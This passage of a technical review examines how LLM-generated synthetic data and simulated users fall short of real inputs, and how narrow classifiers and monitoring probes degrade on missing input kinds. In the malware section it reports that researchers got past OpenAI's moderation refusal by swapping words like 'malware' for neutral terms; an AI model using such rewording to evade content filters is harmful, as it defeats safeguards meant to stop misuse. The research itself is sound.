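| Standard dialogue labels, such as "inform" or "thank" | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The last row deserves little weight, because even two groups of real users differed greatly on it. The result for communication style is much clearer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, has a maximum of about 0.69 with natural logarithms, which it reaches only when two distributions have no overlap. On style, 17 of the 24 simulators scored above 0.6, which means that most of them hardly ever wrote the way real users did.

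The coding clusters that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed contained terse messages, blunt commands and messages from users who treated the assistant purely as a tool. The clusters that Gemini filled but real users rarely did were full of greetings, thanks and enthusiasm.

Using several generators helps only a little if they all miss the same users. Many of the simulators behaved alike, and choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation lowered forward KL only from 0.26 to 0.24.

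Part of the measured gap may come from the assistant models used rather than from the simulators. Both groups of real users had talked to ChatGPT, whereas the simulators talked to a Qwen model, and people's behaviour depends partly on the answers they get. This could explain some differences in later turns, but it probably doesn't explain all the missing terse messages.

### People and simulators on the same customer-service tasks

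In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by giving people and simulators the same agent. They used τ-bench, a test in which a customer asks an AI agent to change a flight booking or return a purchase. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks.

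The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Differences in how people and simulators write may explain the gap. People kept 29.0% of their messages to three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. Politeness markers appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed fragments such as a name and postcode, couldn't identify the order, and took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished the task in three turns.

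The simulators also gave more positive feedback. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had taken part in, its scores were higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. It rated task completion slightly lower than they did. If a team used such feedback to train a narrow model to flag unhappy customers, the training data would probably include too few of them.

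These gaps may be underestimates, because the participants were paid to play a role, while real customers have their own money and travel plans at stake. Most participants were also English speakers living in the United States.

Training a simulator on human behaviour can make it more realistic in some respects. *OdysSim* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 93.2 out of 100 for reacting to the τ-bench agent as people do. Groups of people score 93.5 when Zhou and colleagues compare them with one another. Some of the most capable general assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among the weakest simulators in the same test.

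### Replies that models rarely write

*Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, by Wu and Khatua, gives an example of what is missing from generated replies. It describes a month of trying to train a simulator at Stanford on such replies. In one case, the generator had to reply to a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics were ruining the reader's life. With a basic prompt, it gave a balanced answer. With a more elaborate prompt it took a side, but it gave much the same reasons each time.

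Real people replied in ways the generator rarely or never did. Some mocked the post, others wrote in a different emotional tone, and one analysed why Reddit was becoming more political. Those who simply disagreed gave less predictable reasons, such as that ignoring politics is a privilege many people lack. Wu and Khatua chose these examples as illustrations and did not count how often each kind of reply occurred, so the examples do not measure the uncovered mass.

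They also measured how probable each reply was according to Qwen3-8B, a model that had seen neither set. Replies from GPT-4o-mini were about as probable as Qwen's own, while real replies were less probable and varied much more in probability. Typos, slang and unusual opinions would all lower a reply's probability, so this measure does not separate style from content. Still, the results suggest that a team cannot expect a second language model to add what the first leaves out.

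Finally, Wu and Khatua trained one model on 10,000 generated replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each for similarity to the actual reply. The reward rose steadily on generated data and barely moved on real data. They conclude that progress on synthetic data may not carry over to real users. The reward may also have stayed flat because people respond in so many ways that any one person's reply is hard to predict, so the model may have learned something the reward didn't measure. Both explanations imply that the real replies were much more varied than the generated ones.

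### Personas

Developers often try to widen a generator's output by telling it who is writing, as the persona prompt in *Human or Synthetic?* does. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that prompts generated from personas had less varied wording than prompts written by people. More detailed personas did not noticeably help.

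*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with real ones. Persona prompts covered more of the human reviewers' topics than sampling at different temperatures did, and the proportions of topics were closer to those in the real reviews. But all the models covered a much smaller share of the reviewers' perspectives on those topics than of the topics themselves.

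Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt, based on their findings, that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small test of one prompt, but it shows that correcting one habit can make another worse.

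These results may differ because a persona mostly changes what someone talks about. Book reviewers can talk about anything in the book, so a new persona brings new topics. Simulated customers with a fixed task have to differ in how they write, and a description like "40-year-old accountant" gives the model little information about how that person types.

### Mining the variation from real examples

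Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, take the choice of what to vary away from the generator. Their method has three steps:

1. **Mine.** A language model compares small groups of real examples and lists the attributes they share or differ in. It merges duplicates, then labels every real example with the final list.
2. **Sample.** Ordinary statistical software draws a combination of attributes, using how often each occurs in the real examples and which tend to occur together.
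3. **Render.** The generator writes an example with that combination.

They first tested the method on data whose true variation they knew. They classified daily weather records from ten cities by temperature, sky, wind and precipitation, and GPT-5-mini wrote reports for 300 of the days from 2016. The method had to recover the attributes from those reports and generate new reports. Coverage was the share of weather combinations in each city's 2017 records that appeared at least once among 300 generated reports, averaged over the cities.

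| How GPT-5-mini received its instructions | Coverage | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| City name only | 21% | 0.57 |
| City name and all 300 real-weather reports | 24% | 0.39 |
| Attributes mined from the reports | 68% | 0.18 |
| Attributes from the true list | 83% | 0.15 |

Putting all 300 reports in the prompt (second row) improved the proportions but added almost no new combinations. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on seeds, because the model kept writing about typical days even with the full variation in its prompt. Sampling from the mined attributes closed most of the gap, but the mining step did not produce a separate category for windy days, which accounted for 24 of the 300 reports.

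For the test on coding users, Triaridis and colleagues followed the method of Mehri and colleagues. They mined 84 attributes from 600 real conversations that were not among the 5,000 used for scoring. The most common attribute, opening without a greeting, occurred in 539 of the 600. The persona condition used a public collection filtered for people likely to write code. Coverage here is the share of clusters containing real users that also contain at least one simulated user.

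| Model playing the user | Goal only | Goal and persona | Goal and mined attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 59% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 40% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 40% | 36% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39% | 42% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 26% | 73% |

Personas lowered coverage for four of the five models. Mined attributes raised it for all five, and three quite different models reached 78%. The models could evidently produce many more kinds of behaviour than they did by default. This again suggests that coverage is limited mainly by the choice of what to write rather than the ability to write it.

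The comparison is somewhat unfair to personas, because only the mined attributes contained information about real users of the same service. A team with no real inputs could not mine attributes. The software also discards any attribute that occurs in fewer than 8 of the 600 conversations before sampling, so it never specifically requests behaviour seen in less than about 1.3% of them.

### From simulated users to training data

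A cluster counts as covered if it contains even one simulated conversation, so a coverage figure of 78% does not mean that the simulated conversations represent 78% of users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes frequency into account. For GPT-5.5 it was 0.52 with the goal only and 0.31 with mined attributes. Dividing by its maximum, 0.69, gives a lower limit on the share of simulated conversations that would have to move to another cluster to match the real proportions. That limit was 74% with the goal only and 44% with mined attributes. If a student were trained on the set with mined attributes, its training data would include most kinds of behaviour, but often in the wrong proportions.

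A count of clusters also needs a human benchmark, since a second sample of real users would miss some clusters too. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared models with equally large samples of writing by other people on idea and story generation, and found that the models covered less on average. Triaridis and colleagues give no such benchmark for coding users, so 78% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

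The simulators were given their goals, which probably makes them look better than a generator of training data would. The Warsaw generator had to choose its own topics and got many of the proportions wrong. A short summary of a goal also leaves out background that the real user had, which biases the comparison somewhat in the other direction. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have held the simulators back.

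Many narrow models also process only one message at a time, so some of the measured gaps do not apply to them. For example, a model that sorts first messages never receives users' responses to an answer. For these models, the most relevant rows in the table of behaviours cover requests, background and style, where Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from fairly close to real users to very far from them.

Results from one service may not hold for another. HumanLM-opinion, a simulator from the Stanford project, came close to the best commercial models on WildChat coding, with a forward KL of 0.27. On τ-bench it scored 46.9 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, far below the best simulator's 76.0. WildChat contains conversations from a free chatbot on a site popular with software developers, and Mehri and colleagues used only those in English. The imaginary pharmacy's customers would include people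 who write in other languages and people who paste hospital letters, and a good score on WildChat is very weak evidence that a generated set covers either group.

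## What missing inputs cost in accuracy

A student can do well on some kinds of input missing from its training data and badly on others. Researchers usually measure the total loss in accuracy by training one student on generated examples and another on real ones, then testing both on real inputs. Missing inputs can lower the first student's score, but so can wrong labels, an artificial style or too few examples, and most experiments change several of these at once.

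### Subjective tasks

An early paper, *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), linked the loss in accuracy to how subjective a task is. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 3,000 examples per label for each of ten tasks. They trained some student models on these and others on equal numbers of real examples, so volume cannot explain the difference in accuracy. To rank the tasks by subjectivity, they showed crowd workers two at a time and asked which was more objective.

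The four tasks that workers found most objective lost 3 to 6 points of F1. Sarcasm, humour and the tone of financial news lost 35 to 41. These are the F1 scores for six of the ten tasks:

| Task | Real examples | Generated, no real examples in the prompt | Generated, real examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Spam text messages | 97.2% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
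| Film reviews | 87.6% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Sarcasm in news | 89.9% | 51.1% | 63.6% |
| Humour | 97.0% | 56.0% | 86.9% |

Subjectivity explains only part of the losses in the table. Li and colleagues suggest that subjective tasks need training data with more of the richness of human language, which generated text lacks. But including real examples in the prompt cut the loss on humour from 41 points to 10, though the task was just as subjective. On irony, when the prompt included real examples, the student trained on generated tweets scored 9 points higher than the one trained on real tweets.

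The sarcasm score of 51% is about what guessing would give. A student that had learned only some kinds of sarcasm would still do well on those. A score that low suggests that GPT-3.5's sarcastic texts differed from its sincere ones in ways that real sarcastic and sincere texts don't, which is a problem of labels or style at least as much as coverage.

The students also did better on real examples whose labels people agreed on. Those examples may be more typical, and so better covered, but their labels are also more reliable.

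### Volume

If a generator never writes certain kinds of input, adding more of its output should eventually stop helping. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) saw this in 11 languages in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, guided by ten real examples, wrote training data for sentiment, topic and intent classification. With up to about 100 training examples, models trained on generated data did about as well as those trained on human-labelled data. Beyond that, scores kept rising with human-labelled data but levelled off with generated data. At 400 examples, the gap was as much as 10 points in languages with little or moderate amounts of text online, and 5 points in English and German.

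Consistently wrong labels could produce the same plateau, but they probably weren't the main problem here. With as few as 50 generated examples, students did better on average than the Llama model when it classified the texts itself. Pecher and colleagues attribute the plateau to low diversity, but they did not test that explanation, and they made no special effort to prompt for varied examples.

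Their separate test on English sarcasm turned out differently. Fine-tuned students hardly improved with more examples, whether human or generated, and human data was at most 4 points better. Missing inputs in the generated set can't explain the plateau, since it also occurred with human data. The gap is also far smaller than the one Li and colleagues found for sarcasm, although they used a different generator and different test data.

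A larger training set can also make generated text look more useful than it is. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, studied patents for assistive technology such as hearing aids and wheelchairs. Each patent can have several of 64 labels. They deliberately kept only 165 real patents for training, which left 58 of the labels with two or three examples each. They then added more than 20,000 texts generated by small open models, and the best student model's F1 rose from 0.120 to 0.702.

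A student trained on only the 165 real patents, repeated until the set was as large as the mixed one, scored 0.678. New text therefore accounts for only 0.024 of the 0.582 gain, and the rest came from training for longer on repeated examples. Most teams compare a small real set with a large mixed one and never run this check.

The result depends on the student model. With ModernBERT, a newer text model, duplication scored only 0.354 and generated text scored 0.622, so new text mattered much more. Yousefiramandi and Cooney traced some of ModernBERT's low scores to a numerical fault in training, which makes this comparison less certain.

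Generated text helped rare labels about as much as common ones. Compared with using the 165 patents alone, it raised F1 by 0.40 for labels with two or three real examples and by 0.38 for labels with more than 20. Duplication had a similar effect. When every label counts equally, which gives the rare ones most of the weight, duplication scored 0.423 and generated text scored 0.475. This gap of 0.052 is about twice the gap in the overall score, so new text may have been slightly more useful for rare labels. With all 9,566 real patents, augmentation raised the overall score by only 0.007.

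### Style and labels

The patent experiment also included a student trained without any real patents. It scored 0.290, while the student with duplicated patents scored 0.678 on the same number of training texts. The generators had written examples for every label, so no class was missing. Style is a likely cause, because three of the four prompts asked for something other than a patent, such as a list of questions and answers or a comparison of technologies. The best mixture, 20–30% real patents and the rest generated text, scored 0.704.

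Malware detection gives a more extreme example. In *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection*, Rollinson and Polatidis (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to write records of malicious apps, which list features such as permissions and system call counts. They trained five types of classifier to separate malicious apps from harmless ones and measured recall, the share of real malware each classifier caught. They also reported AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

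| Malware family | Recall, trained on real malware | Recall, trained on generated malware | AUROC, trained on generated malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankBot (steals banking logins) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.18–0.48 | 0.59–0.98 |
| Locker (ransomware) | 0.97–0.99 | 0.01–0.18 | 0.35–0.74 |
| Airpush (unwanted adverts and text messages) | 0.96–0.98 | 0.61–0.79 | 0.86–0.90 |

The losses are large, but they aren't good evidence about coverage. One BankBot classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 and a recall of only 0.39. It ranked almost all the real malware above the harmless apps, but its cut-off was too strict. A looser cut-off would recover most of the missed cases, but choosing it would require real malware.

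The training data may explain the strict cut-off. All the malicious records were generated and all the harmless ones were real, so a classifier could succeed in training just by recognising generated records. It would then classify real malware as harmless, which would produce the high precision and low recall that Rollinson and Polatidis found for BankBot and Airpush.

The labels are also doubtful. OpenAI's moderation system rejected the fine-tuning data because of words like "malware", so Rollinson and Polatidis replaced those words with neutral ones. The prompt for BankBot then asked for realistic records of "FinTech" apps. The fine-tuning examples came from real malware, but BankBot and Locker had only 50 each, and some of the output may have described ordinary banking apps. Airpush, which had the best results, was a much larger family, and the generator trained on 150 of its records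 for three times as long.

Adding generated records to real ones left detection almost unchanged. However, the test set for that comparison also contained generated malware, so the result doesn't show how the mixture would perform on real apps alone.

### Generated images are easier to classify

Image experiments give better evidence that missing content matters. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, Wang, Schmedding and Huber divide the difference between real and generated pictures into appearance (like unrealistic textures), quality (like a fish with two heads) and content (which objects appear in which settings). They took two image generators trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs and trained a classifier on each generator's pictures.

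Classifiers trained on generated pictures correctly classified 86% and 79% of real photographs, while a classifier trained on real photographs correctly classified 94% and 99% of the generated pictures. If the generated pictures had been badly distorted, it should have misclassified many of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the generators mostly left out unusual content, such as a car in the sea, and that the pictures they did produce were easy to classify.

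A filtering step weakens this argument. Before training, the researchers discarded every generated picture for which an existing classifier's confidence in the label was 0.8 or lower. That filter removes difficult and distorted pictures, so the generated sets would look easy even if the generators had produced unusual content. Some of the missing content may have been lost at this step.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues found the same asymmetry with newer generators, but their appendix shows that some of the loss is unrelated to content. They passed real photographs through three autoencoders of the kind many image generators use to compress and rebuild pictures, then trained classifiers on the rebuilt copies. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell from 73.0% to between 69.7% and 70.6%, although the content was the same. When the classifiers could use only fine detail, accuracy fell from 51.6%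 to about 37%. A student trained on perfectly varied pictures from such a generator would therefore probably still lose a few points of accuracy.

### Adding generated images to real ones

Many teams have some real images and want to add synthetic ones. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tested this on 362 photographs of actors and medical manikins with makeup wounds. They used the photographs to develop robots that assess casualties after a disaster. Four hours of work typically produced only 8 to 16 usable photographs. The five tasks were to recognise severe bleeding and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs.

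The study compared seven generative methods with two simple ones: duplicating images, and AugMix, which blends randomly distorted copies of each photograph. Some generative methods altered real photographs, others learned from them and produced new images, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 worked from text prompts alone. Each method expanded the training data to 2,000 images per class.

No generative method consistently beat AugMix, and results changed with the classifier. On arm injuries, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model raised average recall across the classes to 44.1%, compared with 37.8% for AugMix. With a different type of classifier, the same method did 5 points worse than AugMix. The test photographs came from only about 60 people and Zhang and colleagues used one fixed split per task, so individual scores are unreliable and the lack of a consistent winner is more convincing.

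Many of the generated images lacked the dirt, bad lighting and awkward camera angles of the real photographs, which suggests poor coverage. Methods that altered real photographs stayed closer to the real data, as measured with embeddings, and tended to help more than methods that produced new scenes.

Zhang and colleagues also picked about 50 good images from each of five methods and gave them to classifiers trained on real photographs. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on these images than on matched real ones. The researchers take this to mean that generators produce textbook cases that the classifier can already handle. Their selection probably also raised recall, because people who choose clear, correctly labelled images tend to choose easy ones.

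A repeat of the experiment used photographs of welds, starting from 500 real images per class. AugMix scored 80.5%, and the generative methods scored between 75.4% and 77.8%. A classifier trained on 2,000 real images per class scored only 77.5%. If four times as many real photographs didn't help, there was probably little missing content for a generator to supply, so this test provides little evidence about coverage.

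Generated images have worked better on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Azizi and colleagues in which adding images from a diffusion model consistently raised accuracy for two families of classifier. Zhang and colleagues also cite gains in medical imaging, including in classifying skin disease.

These results are compatible with the trauma study. On ImageNet, the real photographs stay in the training set and already cover most kinds of picture, so generated ones can add variety without having to fill large gaps. The generator's training data also probably included many everyday objects and few simulated wounds. Most medical images come from standardised equipment, so their angles and lighting vary much less than those in photographs of a disaster scene. Even for ordinary photographs, though, Geng and colleagues found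 that classifiers trained on real pictures retrieved from a generator's training data were better than those trained on its output.

### Removing one kind at a time

The most direct evidence comes from *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), which removed one kind of input from the training data for probes and left the rest unchanged. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Developers use probes to monitor conversations because they take little compute to run, and usually train them on generated examples.

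The probes had to detect three things:

- **High stakes:** whether the situation is high-stakes. The four test distributions were chatbot conversations, medical transcripts, dialogues between doctors and patients, and records of a model using software tools.
- **Harm:** whether an assistant's reply could harm a person. There were four test distributions, including everyday dilemmas and requests that the assistant should refuse.
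- **Instructions:** whether a reply does what the user asked. The six test distributions covered different failures, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document, or repeating an old answer after the user supplies a new document.

The fourteen distributions, each counted as one kind of input, contain 6,462 conversations in total. Probes trained on real examples from the test distributions reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts, so each concept was learnable by a probe.

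Four language models wrote training conversations of every kind. For each kind, Checkervarty trained probes on examples of that kind alone, on the whole set, and on the whole set without that kind, then tested them on real conversations of that kind. Because all the examples came from the same set, the comparison largely separates the effect of a missing kind from the effects of labels and style. Checkervarty then repeated the experiment with real training examples.

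The table shows medians. The half-gain size is the number of examples at which a probe reaches half of its eventual improvement, so it is much smaller than the number needed to finish training. The transfer score is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds from the same source.

| Measure | Training examples | High stakes | Harm | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
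| Half-gain size, own kind only | Generated | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| | Real | 12 | 9 | 17 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Generated | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| | Real | 16 | 20 | 75 |
| Improvement kept without own kind | Generated | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| | Real | 95% | 76% | 51% |
| Transfer score | Generated | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| | Real | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A probe needs about the same small number of examples to learn a single kind of input, whatever the concept. Concepts differ in how much training on the other kinds helps. Suppose that training on every kind raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.95. If the generated set lacked the kind being tested, a typical high-stakes probe would still reach 0.93, but an instruction probe would reach only 0.80. Based on the figures for real examples, the instruction probe would reach 0.73.

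Cutting the training set from 590 generated examples to 80 affected the concepts in the same order, lowering AUROC by at most 0.02 for high stakes, 0.06 for harm and 0.21 for instructions. Checkervarty calculates that differences in transfer account for 79% of the log-scale gap in half-gain size between instructions and the other two concepts with generated examples, and 66% with real examples.

Probes also lost accuracy when they were trained on generated examples of the right kind. Their AUROC typically levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for real examples. Adding more generated examples of the same kind did not close the gap, so the generators had not reproduced those inputs faithfully.

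These probes may understate how much accuracy other narrow models lose when inputs are missing. A probe on a 27-billion-parameter model can use what that model has already learned, while a small student has less to build on. When Checkervarty used a model with one billion parameters, the probes could not learn the instruction task at all. Three concepts are also too few to show how common either pattern is.

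### When other kinds teach the missing one

The probe results suggest a general principle: a gap costs accuracy to the extent that the kinds in the training data fail to teach the missing one. For a missing kind c:

cost = P(c) × (error rate without examples of c − error rate with them)

The total loss in accuracy cannot exceed the share of real inputs that the training data leaves out. In the pharmacy example, pasted documents make up 7% of messages, and the student gets 40% of them wrong. If training on pasted documents would cut that to 10%, leaving them out adds 21 errors per 1,000 messages. Suppose 10% of another pharmacy's real messages are in capital letters, but its training set has none. If the student gets 3% of these wrong and would get 2% wrong after training on examples, the gap causes only 1 extra error per 1,000 messages.

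High-stakes situations probably have a lot in common across formats. A medical emergency involves danger and urgency in both a doctor's notes and a chat, so a probe that learns to detect these in one can detect them in the other. Failures to follow instructions have much less in common. A probe can detect a refusal from its standard wording, but that doesn't help it detect a reply that contradicts a document. In the experiment with real examples, probes trained only on refusals did little better than chance on the other five kinds of instruction failure.

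Transfer can also work in only one direction. Probes trained on real examples of every instruction failure except refusals kept 85% of their improvement on refusals. A kind of failure can therefore be left out with little loss of accuracy, even when examples of it can't replace examples of the other kinds.

Leaving out one kind of input can reduce accuracy much more than the average suggests. Harm-detection probes lost little overall when inputs were missing, but without generated examples of requests that the assistant should refuse, they kept only 35% of their improvement on that kind. In contrast, probes did better on one set of chatbot conversations when the training data left out generated examples of that kind. Those examples were evidently poor imitations, because real examples of the same kind did help. Estimates for single kinds are very uncertain, so these two cases deserve less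 weight than the medians.

Naming every kind of input in the prompt helped most where training on one kind did not improve accuracy on the others. Averaged over the four generators, it raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 for instructions and from 0.88 to 0.93 for high stakes. It made almost no difference for harm, which stayed at 0.89. When the prompt described the instruction task only in general terms, adding data could lower AUROC. One generator's probes fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

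A team can estimate transfer from generated data before it has any real inputs. Let K be the number of kinds and T the transfer score. Checkervarty proposes this estimate of how many times larger the half-gain size is for a mixed set than for a single kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is 1 if training on each kind fully transfers to the others (T = 1), and K if nothing transfers (T = 0.5). For instructions, the formula gives 3.0 with the transfer score from generated examples, less than half the measured value of 6.3. With real examples it gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. A team with only generated data would therefore tend to underestimate how many examples it needs. This is probably because generated conversations of different kinds share a style, which makes them more alike than real conversations.

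## How models behave on inputs unlike their training data

Developers often use "unpredictable" to describe several different problems that models have on unfamiliar inputs. Two copies of a model that agree in testing may disagree on a new kind of input. A model may give a wrong answer with very high confidence. A language model may also do something unrelated to its job, such as giving dangerous personal advice after training only on computer code.

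### Copies that agree only in testing

Odunlami and colleagues proved that a student model can do well on synthetic data and fail on every input its training set lacks. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this worst case, but milder disagreements between models with the same test score are common.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they trained on. Test scores can't be used to choose between these models, so something arbitrary, such as the network's random initial weights, determines which one the developer gets.

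Researchers trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated photographs.

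The fall in average accuracy is a more familiar problem than the spread between copies. The spread is evidence of underspecification, because if the training data had taught every copy the same wrong rule, they would all have failed in much the same way. The spread also depends on how the photographs are changed. When the researchers altered brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

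A second experiment more closely resembles the case where a kind of input is missing. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on these images than on the standard test. Two copies whose confidence was equally reliable on the four familiar cameras behaved quite differently on the new one. The pharmacy's student model could have the same problem with discharge letters, and no test on synthetic messages would reveal it.

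More recent work finds similar instability within a single training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3 on simple problems with a tempting wrong answer. One prompt showed sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, then asked for 68 − 60. A model that follows the pattern answers 4 instead of the correct 8.

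The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% on such problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout. Larger models were less prone to these swings but still had them on harder tasks. The problems are deliberately artificial, so the size of the swings is weak evidence about everyday use. But the swings show that the 2020 finding still holds for much larger models, and that the way a model generalises can change greatly while its test scores stay steady.

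### Shortcuts in generated text

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer in the training photographs, and a model had to use it to get the best test score. But the ink will be missing if the model is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

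Generated text can have a similar problem. Developers often choose a label first, such as "urgent", and then prompt for a message that fits it. The generator may respond with stock phrases that real customers seldom use. Suppose "I'm really worried" appears in 90% of the pharmacy's generated urgent messages and 5% of the others, and half of the training messages are urgent. A student model that relied only on this phrase would be right 92.5% of the time on synthetic messages. If real customers use the phrase in only 10% of their urgent messages, the same model would miss the other 90% of those messages.

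The student could avoid the shortcut by learning from the symptoms that the generated messages also describe. Whether it does may depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, using 5 pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning seeds for each. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.

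Mixing real and generated examples can create another shortcut if the mixture differs between labels, as it did for the malware classifiers that Rollinson and Polatidis trained. A synthetic test set contains the same misleading patterns as the training set, so a model that relies on a shortcut gets a higher test score, which hides the problem.

### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier usually reports a probability for each label, and these probabilities can remain extreme even on inputs far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed this theoretically for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

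Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input. Someone who moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and never leaves it. From there on, the scores change at constant rates. If no two labels' scores change identically with the input, the gap between the highest score and the rest almost always grows without limit. The network turns the scores f₁ to f_K into probabilities with the formula:

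probability of label k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

As the gap grows, the probability of one label approaches 100%, whether or not that label is right.

A model can be almost certain of a wrong answer when an input is far outside its training range. Suppose a model takes a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius and learns from readings between 36 and 40 that anything above 38 is urgent. Its score for "urgent" is 2(x − 38), and its score for "not urgent" is 0. The probability of "urgent" is 73% at 38.5 degrees and 98% at 40 degrees. A user then enters 98.6, a normal temperature in Fahrenheit. The score for "urgent" is 121, and its probability differs from 100% by less than one part in 10⁵². Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to make a classifier less confident, but the model would still become almost certain at higher readings.

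The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. It also does not apply directly to text of limited length, because only finitely many such texts exist. A text classifier can still be confidently wrong, but the theorem does not prove that it must be.

### Drift towards a constant answer

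By contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions tended to move towards the same answer for every input. This answer was close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best single prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that means the proportions of the labels in the training set. If 20% of the pharmacy's training messages are urgent, the constant answer is a 20% probability of "urgent".

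The tests covered eight datasets, several network designs and three ways of scoring errors. A simple classifier was trained to tell each test set from the training data, as a measure of how different the two were. The easier they were to tell apart, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the constant answer.

Training tunes each layer to respond to the few directions in which training inputs vary. An input unlike the training data has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The later layers then depend mainly on constants stored in the network. Kang and colleagues found that these constants alone produce an output close to the optimal constant solution. They measured the shrinking signal in image classifiers and proved a version of the result for simplified networks.

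Developers can plan for this drift. With ordinary training and a cut-off of 50%, the pharmacy's student would label a message "not urgent" if it predicted a 20% probability of urgency, and missing an urgent message is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose instead that the penalty is 20 for missing an urgent message and 1 for a false alarm, and that the student learns to predict the penalty for each answer. Averaged over the training set, the penalty is 4 for "not urgent" (20% of 20) and 0.8 for "urgent" (80% of 1). A student that drifted towards these averages would choose "urgent" and send the strange message to a pharmacist. Lowering the cut-off to 5% would have much the same effect.

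Kang and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers that could also decline to answer. A correct label scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining scored 0. With ten equally common labels, always giving the same label averages −3.5 points, so declining is the best constant answer. Networks trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the pictures became less like the training data, while standard classifiers never did.

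The evidence is weaker for text. Only one of the eight datasets contained text. It consisted of Amazon reviews from new groups of reviewers, and the researchers kept only the reviews that the model misclassified, to enlarge the shift. A model is probably less confident about those anyway. The networks also learned from real data, so the results do not show how students trained on generated data behave. Finally, the drift is an average over a test set, and individual predictions in that set can still be confident and wrong.

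There are exceptions. When the researchers altered images of digits to fool the classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant answer. Another network, which estimated people's ages from photographs, gave higher ages when the photographs contained speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

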